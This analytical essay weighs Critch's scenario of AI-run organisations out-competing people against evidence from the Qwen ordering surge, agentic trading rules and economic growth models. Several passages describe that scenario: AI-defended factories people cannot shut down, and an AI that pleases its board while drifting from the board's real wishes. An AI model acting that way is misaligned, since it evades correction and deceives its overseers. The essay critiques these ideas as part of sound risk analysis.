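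Alibaba counted 10 million orders in the first nine hours, an average of about 310 a second. Most of the 300,000 shops could have managed an even share of these, which was 33 orders each, or one every 16 minutes, but customers crowded into some of them. *AI消费｜「千问」代点奶茶爆单 内地9小时破千万* (2026), a Chinese-language news report from the next morning, describes a shop with more than 1,000 drinks waiting and another with about ten times the previous day's orders. Some shops' ordering systems crashed, and several shops closed temporarily because they could not keep up.

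The delays also affected people who had not used Qwen. In Guangzhou, a customer ordered half an hour ahead through a tea chain's own ordering system and still waited more than half an hour at the shop, because staff were busy with orders placed through Qwen.

A tea shop's backlog can outlast the surge that caused it. Suppose a shop can make 60 drinks an hour and normally sells 20. If orders rise tenfold to 200 an hour, the backlog grows by 140 an hour and passes 1,000 in a little over seven hours. When orders return to normal, the shop can clear only 40 drinks of the backlog an hour, so it needs another 25 hours to catch up. The backlog grows steadily, without any feedback, because software can take more orders at once but the staff can't make drinks any faster.

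The app itself may have had a feedback loop, with failed requests leading to more requests. Alibaba said that users asked Qwen to "help me buy" more than 30 million times that day, about three times for every completed order. Many users complained that the app had frozen, so some of the extra requests were probably repeated attempts. If two in three requests failed and each failure led to one more attempt, the feedback gain would be two-thirds, and 10 million intended purchases would produce 30 million requests. That matches the reported numbers, although people may also have repeated requests for other reasons.

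People eventually give up when an order keeps failing, but an agent may keep trying until it succeeds, and it can try again within seconds. If two requests in three failed and each failure led to two further attempts, each request would lead to an average of 1.33 more (a gain of 1.33), and the load would grow until something broke. Programmers usually prevent this by making software wait longer after each failure. Shopping agents from different companies would all need such a rule, because an overloaded shop receives requests from all of them.

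Alibaba's vouchers for free drinks explain more of the surge than Qwen's abilities do. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen App's CNY Campaign Attracts Over 120 Million Orders* covers the first six days. That many orders would have exhausted the entire 3 billion yuan budget if each had used a full 25-yuan voucher. Benzinga's *Alibaba's AI Just Handled 200 Million Orders* reports nearly 200 million orders over the two-week campaign, including groceries, cinema tickets and flights. The budget could still have covered an average of 15 yuan per order.

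Alibaba's order counts have not been independently verified, but outside data confirm that very many people used the app. QuestMobile, a Chinese research firm, counted more than 73.5 million users on 7 February, according to Michigan Public (2026). Morgan Stanley's analysts put the figure at about 17 million before the holiday. Daily use had fallen by late March, after the free drinks had run out.

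Alibaba calls the campaign a milestone for shopping by agents, and about 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase through it. It is weaker evidence about autonomous agents, because a person asked for each purchase. But it shows that one company's AI app can send hundreds of orders a second to shops that had no time to prepare. Agents that buy on a schedule or react to a discount could do the same without a person requesting each order.

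### Three days to slow the orders

The campaign also shows how long one company took to intervene outside financial markets. Alibaba knew about the problem on the first day, when Qwen's staff told users that they were urgently adding computing capacity and suggested trying again later. On Sunday, Qwen announced on the social network Weibo that it was overloaded and asked users to give it a break. By Monday it had stopped issuing coupons, according to Baptista's (2026) Reuters report, *Alibaba's overloaded AI chatbot stops issuing coupons, asks shoppers for patience*. A longer copy of the story on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC adds that Qwen was refusing repeated requests to buy.

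Alibaba noticed within hours that something was wrong, but took between two and three days to restrict purchases. Citigroup's trader in 2022, by contrast, was unaware of the mistake for most of the 14 minutes before the order stopped. Alibaba spent most of its delay adding capacity so that it could take even more orders. It was paying for the surge and wanted it to succeed. A company in that position may leave its agents running long after it has noticed the harm to others.

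The restriction was temporary. Qwen told shoppers that their coupons would remain valid until 28 February, and total orders rose from just over 120 million on 11 February to nearly 200 million by the end of the campaign.

The shops acted sooner than Alibaba. Each could close its doors or its ordering system on the first day without asking permission, and each had a direct reason to do so. Closing protected a shop's own staff but may have sent some customers to other shops. Similarly, in the 2010 flash crash, each market maker that stopped buying left more sell orders for the others to absorb.

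On the first day, WeChat, the messaging app owned by Alibaba's rival Tencent, blocked the codes that Qwen's users were sending to invite their friends. Both people received a voucher for each successful invitation, up to 21 per person, so the invitations helped the campaign grow. WeChat had previously blocked similar promotions for Tencent's own AI app and for Baidu's, so it was probably enforcing its usual policy rather than trying to protect tea shops. The block still reduced the gain by closing one route through which the campaign spread.

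The delay did little lasting damage because the main harm was late drinks and tired staff. A delay of two or three days would be far too long if agents were selling shares, and it could be harmful if they were buying up medicines or fuel.

### What the Bank of England expects

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, including agents, in a way that would present systemic risk. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to MPs dated 1 April 2026, reports this view. The committee thought the risk was likely to grow, perhaps rapidly, because firms intended to expand their use of the technology. It asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

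The small sums at Robinhood fit that judgement, although the committee made it before Robinhood launched agentic trading. The committee was also considering market falls that AI can cause even if people make every trade. Earlier in the year, investors had sold software companies' shares for fear that AI would damage their businesses, and a fall in the shares of AI companies could hurt lenders as the industry borrows more.

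Breeden was more urgent in her June speech, saying that existing rules had not anticipated autonomous agents and that having a person approve everything they do was "unlikely to be realistic". By Robinhood's figures, an agent makes 200 queries a day. A customer who spent ten seconds approving each one would need more than half an hour a day, and most customers would soon approve without reading. Approving only the trades would take much less time, and a customer may spot a bad trade more easily than a bad search.

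Requiring customers to approve each trade could help even if they approved every one. Some would answer within seconds, others at lunch and a few the next day, so their sales would reach the market over hours and buyers would have time to absorb them. However, Robinhood makes approval optional, and the customers who most want to profit by reacting quickly to news have the strongest reason to turn it off.

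Breeden also asked whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose one. The Bank is first working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to learn which features of agents make them trade as a herd. They may also use the simulations to test whether developers could build public goals, such as avoiding a crash, into the agents' objectives.

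That idea looks hard to apply to small investors' agents. An agent that held on to its owner's shares for the good of the market would lose money if others sold first, so owners would prefer agents that would sell. A rule that applied to every agent would avoid this problem, and a limit on orders would be easier to enforce than a goal of protecting the market.

Breeden's most immediate worry is cyberattacks by AI agents rather than trading, because one attack or faulty repair could disable several financial firms at once. A trading halt would not help customers whose bank had stopped working. She wants those firms to be able to recover quickly, and she asks whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic services.

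The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June discussion among people from banks, technology companies and other organisations, and do not state the Bank's policy. The members thought trouble could spread between firms within minutes if an AI provider or other shared infrastructure failed. Errors that many firms share might spread more slowly, and a supervisor might see them only by comparing firms, because each firm's own records could look normal. Similarly, testing one trading agent cannot show whether hundreds would fail together.

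The members also doubted that human approval would work everywhere. They preferred to run exercises in which staff practise responding to an AI failure, and to set fixed limits on what a model's output can cause other software to do. Those limits resemble the broker's checks that would have stopped Knight Capital within seconds. The exercises could also save time during a crash, because staff would already have agreed who is allowed to shut the system down.

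### Who could stop the agents

Several parties can already stop some agents, but each of them controls only part of the system.

| Who acts | What they can stop | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | One agent, by refusing approval, setting a trading limit or moving the money out | Everybody else's agents |
| Broker | All orders from its customers' agentic accounts | Agents at other brokers |
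| AI company | Decisions by its models, at every broker that uses them | Orders and programs that are already in place |
| Exchange | All trading in a share, by people and agents alike | Trading in other assets |

Brokers are in the best position to act quickly. Robinhood gives each agent its own account, so customers who don't borrow can lose only what they put into it. In a crash, it may matter more that Robinhood can tell agents' orders from people's, so it could block the agents while leaving human buyers free to trade. A broker loses that ability if customers let an agent log in to their ordinary account and trade for them.

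A limit on an agent's sales per hour would work better than a limit on each trade. Robinhood lets customers cap how much an agent trades at a time. With a $500 cap, an agent would need four orders to sell a $1,700 holding. If it spaced them over several minutes, buyers would have more time to appear, and selling in instalments did prevent some of the crashes Wang and Saxena studied. But if it sent all four within a second, the cap would achieve almost nothing.

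OpenAI and Anthropic supply all the models in the Robinhood demonstration, and both also have customers at other firms. Either company could therefore block agents' trades more widely than any broker could. It could stop its models from making new trades at every firm that uses them, provided it could distinguish trading from other uses. But this would stop purchases as well as sales. In 2010 the withdrawal of automated buyers deepened the fall in many shares, and a sudden cut-off could do the same if agents had become important buyers.

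Rules published in 2024 let British regulators oversee such suppliers if the Treasury designates them as critical to the financial system. MPs wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. It had designated none when Breeden wrote to the MPs in April, although officials were gathering evidence. The rules address failures in a supplier's service, but agents can crash a share price even when the service is working.

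Brokers could halt agents' sales together without a new central switch. If 5,400 agents at ten brokers all sold the same share, each broker would see about 540 of them, which might not look unusual, but every broker can see the price. All ten could follow a common rule that blocks agents' sales of any share that falls too fast, as the halt in Wang and Saxena's simulation did, without sharing customer information. They would also have to agree how to restart, perhaps by releasing the agents a few at a time, or the delayed sales could all arrive together when the halt ended.

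Brokers have little reason to adopt such a rule on their own. A customer whose agent cannot sell during a fall may move to a broker that allows it. The same pressure keeps crypto exchanges open. It is also unclear whether a broker would have to pay for the damage its customers' agents cause. Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not financial advice and compares the agent's suggestions to those of a friend or the internet, while Roberts describes the law as unsettled. As long as the customer bears the loss, a regulator will probably have to require the halt.

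## Could a flash economy grow as fast as the story says?

The agents at Robinhood and in Alibaba's app trade or order things that people have already made. In Critch's story, similar agents win contracts with almost every major company within 150 days and begin covering the Earth with factories at the start of the second year. To do this, they must bargain, improve their own methods, find partners in most industries, take over physical production and defend what they build. Software can already bargain and do some AI research. But people decide how soon companies sign contracts, and supplies of machinery and energy limit how soon new factories can open. Critch's timeline is therefore much too short, even on optimistic assumptions about AI.

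### Bargaining, and getting companies to sign

Bargaining by email needs no new technology. If reading and answering a message costs 12 cents, the same as a trading decision in the earlier example, an agent could write to 50,000 companies for $6,000. But today's agents lack judgement. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace they favoured the first offer, and the agent running Anthropic's shop gave discounts to staff who asked. An organisation that bargained like that would probably run out of money long before it could buy a mine.

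Even if better models fix this, the company at the other end still has to check the supplier, agree terms and change how its staff work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect that stage to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products and changing organisations to benefit from it. In one of their examples, factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until their owners reorganised the buildings and the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

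Evidence from companies fits their view so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators that should move if machines were freeing the economy from its dependence on labour. On 1 July 2026, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab did not consider this decisive, because output was growing at about its historical average and both strong indicators were continuing older trends. The indicator most relevant to Critch's story is the share of spending on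 a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. That share would reach 100 per cent if machines could reproduce themselves without human labour, but for electronics it is flat or falling slightly.

Binder (2026) offers a good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He thinks it would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains, because a company can hand it a task as it would to an employee. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Binder adds that a few more years for adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

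Delays matter for the flash economy because its whole story takes about two years. Even if Binder is right that slow adoption only postpones rapid growth, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that companies won't reorganise themselves in five months.

### AI research that speeds itself up

By day 90 of the story, many of the organisations run their own AI research programmes. Real AI companies have made a start on this. OpenAI's agents finish almost half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which puts the figure at about four times. These figures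 rely on people's own estimates or count code rather than discoveries, so they are better evidence of the trend than of its size.

Critch's story needs more than faster research. It needs progress that keeps accelerating without a growing supply of researchers and computers. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and more research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop sustains its own acceleration if

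(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5, which means that algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient add about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

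At 9 per cent, the product is about 0.6. This acts like a feedback gain below 1 in a market cascade, so the loop's extra improvement levels off. If research effort rises by 1 per cent and stays there, algorithms eventually become about 2.4 per cent more efficient, compared with 1 per cent without the loop.

This result could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. With that figure and their other assumptions, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But the threshold would rise if research resources have grown faster than they assume. That is also possible, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think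 AI's effect on research is getting stronger, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Nobody can settle the matter just by watching how fast models improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, at which feedback grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. Research can cross this threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid below it, for example because companies are buying more computers.

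Crossing the threshold might bring only a short spurt. Suppose half the computing needed to train a model goes on a process that AI can improve, and half on one that it can't. Even if AI cut the computing for the first process to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Experiments are another limit, because AI companies need computers to test ideas as well as to think of them. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

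Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration could be narrow. AI might become far better at writing efficient code, which a computer can check quickly, without getting much better at other work. The organisations in Critch's story need to design mining machines and predict how governments will behave, and better code alone would not give them those skills.

Some researchers expect AI to overcome such limits through the amount of research it can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that models become about ten times cheaper to run each year, while the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would multiply AI research effort by 25 each year, while human effort grows by about 4 per cent. Once AI and human researchers contributed equally, their total effort would grow 13-fold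 in the following year. On this basis, the paper predicts a century of technological progress in less than ten years, with slower gains in fields that depend on expensive or lengthy experiments.

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold acceleration. At that rate, Critch's two years would contain about twenty years of ordinary progress, which could well produce capable robots but is much less likely to produce factories that copy themselves in hours.

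### Factories that build factories

In the story, each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If new factories start work the next day, the number of factories multiplies by six daily. One factory becomes 363 million after 11 days and 2.2 billion after 12. The resource limits make little difference if they only limit how long each factory lasts. Even if every factory closed after one day, the number would grow fivefold daily and pass a billion on day 13.

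Shared resources are a much tighter limit. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. If each factory contained 1,000 tonnes, the 1.7 million factories standing after eight days would have used most of a year's supply. If each took up one hectare, they would run out of land on day 14. Critch describes the expansion as lasting months, so it must slow drastically within the first two weeks.

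Assembly in six hours is more plausible than it sounds, since builders have put up a house in 3.5 hours without robots, as Critch notes. But they presumably had every part ready, and making the parts had taken much longer. A self-reproducing factory has to make or buy the steel, motors, chips and electricity for its copies, and expand the industries that supply them.

Real projects take months or years even when their owners are in a hurry. Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai car factory in January 2019 and delivered the first cars built there in late December. xAI says it set up its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building and bought the chips from Nvidia. The chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

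Suppose each of Critch's factories could still start five more every day, but each new factory took a year to finish. With unlimited materials, the number of factories would double about every six weeks instead of every nine hours. That is much faster than anything in industrial history, so construction time alone does not explain why real growth is slow.

Binder calculates how fast the supply of materials and machinery would let the economy grow. His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, explains the method. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to work out how quickly the whole economy could reproduce itself if robots and computers replaced all the workers and it reinvested as much as it could.

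Binder finds that output would double roughly every year, based on 2017 US production methods in 402 industries. It would still double in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and new factories are useless without workers to run them. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would cover its cost in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

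| What is growing | Time to double | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Critch's factories | 9 hours | 4 days |
| The same factories if each took a year to build | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| Binder's automated economy at its fastest | About 1 year | About 10 years |
| Binder's economy, reinvesting half its output | 20 months | 17 years |
| Binder's economy, without fossil fuels | Between 1.5 and 2 years | 15 to 20 years |

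At its fastest, Binder's economy takes more than 900 times as long to double as Critch's factories do. It also cannot start at that speed because, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out, today's industry makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Total output would take several years to double, so it would probably not have doubled by the end of Critch's story.

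An economy cannot grow faster than its slowest essential industry allows. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that, with current technology, this industry is energy. It compares how long each industry's equipment must run to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need.

Binder's estimate could also be too low. It assumes no new technology, although a robot economy would have an enormous number of AI engineers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* raises the maximum rate by removing equipment and services that exist only for human workers, bringing average plants up to the standard of the best, and using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. But construction delays matter more as growth speeds up, because a new plant cannot help build others until it is finished.

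Leaving a few jobs to people would slow growth less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, and production could grow about twentyfold before labour ran short.

The calculation describes what happens after full automation, and Binder does not think current systems are close to that. His attempts to automate his job have failed. His work makes it plausible that industry could one day double every year or two, but it does not support the idea of a factory that makes five more factories every day.

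### Who would defend the factories

In Critch's story, the organisations end up with facilities too well defended for people to shut down. A factory without workers might need few guards, and armed drones already exist. But every factory stands on some country's land, and no AI-run organisation today could resist a government that cut off its electricity, froze its bank accounts or sent in troops.

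How long governments would keep their advantage depends on how fast AI-run industry grows. Suppose it starts with 1 per cent of world industry while the rest stands still. If it doubles every year, it would take more than six and a half years to match the rest. At the pace of Critch's factories, it would take about two and a half days. The story's speed matters most at this step, because governments would have many chances to act over several years while they were still stronger, but almost none in two days.

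One commenter on Critch's post argued that governments would use those chances. A few large powers produce much of the world's output, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their own AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that an AI-run economy was about to kill them. The leaders would have a direct interest in stopping it, as they do in avoiding nuclear war.

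The factories might not need their own army if a government had reasons to protect them. In one of the slower versions of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries follow or lose influence. Binder expects a worldwide ban to fail for a similar reason, since any country that allowed the robots would be far richer within a few years. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rivals, including weapons.

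This danger does not require AI to rebel. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. A government whose machines supplied money and military power could ignore its people, as some rulers with large oil revenues already do.

### Whether competition would push people aside

Critch argues that competition can push people aside at any speed, and he takes no view on the exact pace, so showing that factories cannot multiply in days does not refute him. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what people want), challenged Critch's argument in the discussion of his post.

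Christiano asked why an AI-run company would keep pursuing production if its AI did what the shareholders wanted. Such a company would still automate, trade quickly and invest heavily, but it would use the proceeds to benefit its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work hard to secure them. In his view, the disaster in the story happens because the AI systems know their owners would want something else but do not care. He therefore thinks researchers should concentrate on aligning each system with the people it works for.

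Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small imperfections can add up. He imagined a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to run the company without them. The AI may even warn that it will serve the board less well as a result. Every board wishes its rivals would stop doing this, but none can stop alone without falling behind. Critch saw this as a failure of companies to reach an agreement, and wanted more research on how they could.

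Christiano did not accept that this AI was nearly aligned. He thought an AI that keeps a board happy in the short run while drifting away from what the board really wants was a central example of misalignment.

They also disagreed about how much companies would gain by ignoring human needs. Christiano compared an investor who saves 99 per cent of income with one who saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the second investor's share would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is only about 31 per cent, and the second investor is still almost 7,000 times as rich as at the start. An economy that doubled every year would grow 10,000-fold in about 13 years. A company that looked after people would therefore lose only a little of its influence.

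Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He worried about the early years, when a group that put efficiency first might gain many advantages, each too small to alarm a regulator, until its rivals copied it. Christiano asked where those advantages would come from. He argued that someone who cares about people can also invest for the future, and that companies have no reason to give useful discoveries to foreign competitors just because both want to produce more.

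Christiano's argument about saving is more convincing, since Critch gave no reason why kindness should take many resources. Critch's point about the board meetings is stronger, because supervision takes time even when an AI is honest. But whether the board can safely give up its meetings depends on what the AI does next. Better alignment makes it safer to skip them, and an agreement between companies reduces the need to.

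In 2021, Critch judged competition to be a larger danger than a takeover by a single power. He put the chance of such a race between cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and gave a takeover about 3 per cent at most. Both figures are his judgement, not calculations.

### Why a crash reverses and a takeover might not

Investors helped to end the 2010 crash because they could profit from buying cheap shares. Nobody would profit in this way from ending a flash economy. A family that refuses a free house has to pay for one, and a country that bans automated factories grows more slowly than its neighbours. To end a flash economy, people would have to accept losses, probably through laws and international agreements.

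The buyers in 2010 also did not depend on the crash for anything. Early in Critch's story, many people and institutions are still independent in the same way, including competitors, customers, courts and governments. Towards the end, everyone relies on the automated economy for food and housing, and nobody can correct it from outside.

The crash does support one part of the story, that automated systems can act faster than the people responsible for them can respond. The same could happen with contracts or scientific discoveries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem with a scenario in which the developments of 1925 to 2025 happen in the ten years after 1925. People would still think at the same speed but would have less time for each decision. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations,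 thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one they reached.

People did not permanently lose control in the 2010 crash, so it isn't evidence that they could. The market's recovery also doesn't show that an automated economy would recover. The companies behind the shares were still sound in 2010, whereas by the time it crashed, an automated economy might have taken over farmland and replaced the people who knew how to run things.

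Critch's supporters can also reply that a permanent loss of control doesn't have to happen quickly. Imagine a country that gets a growing share of its food from automated farms and lets its other farms close. It has three months of food in storage and could replace lost production at a steady pace over two years. If it shut down automated farms that supplied a share d of its food, the shortfall would average d/2 over those two years, or d years' worth of food in total. Its storage holds a quarter of a year's worth, so it can shut the automated farms down safely only while they supply less than 25 per cent of its food.

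If that share rises by two percentage points a year from zero, the country passes the safe limit in the thirteenth year. Every decision in this example is slow enough for a person to follow, and the government has plenty of time to act. But it has little reason to, because each year's change is small and probably makes food cheaper.

Unlike a fast takeover, a slow one would require people to keep expanding the farms despite accidents, some of which would probably happen over thirteen years. Competition might lead them to do so, especially if engineers could repair each fault without addressing the dependence itself. But each accident would also give people a reason to reconsider while they could still shut the farms down.

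The country could keep that option by storing more food or paying some ordinary farms to stay open. In this example, a six-month store would raise the safe limit to 50 per cent. Either measure would cost money every year to protect against something that might never happen, and the spending would become harder to justify the longer the automated farms worked well.
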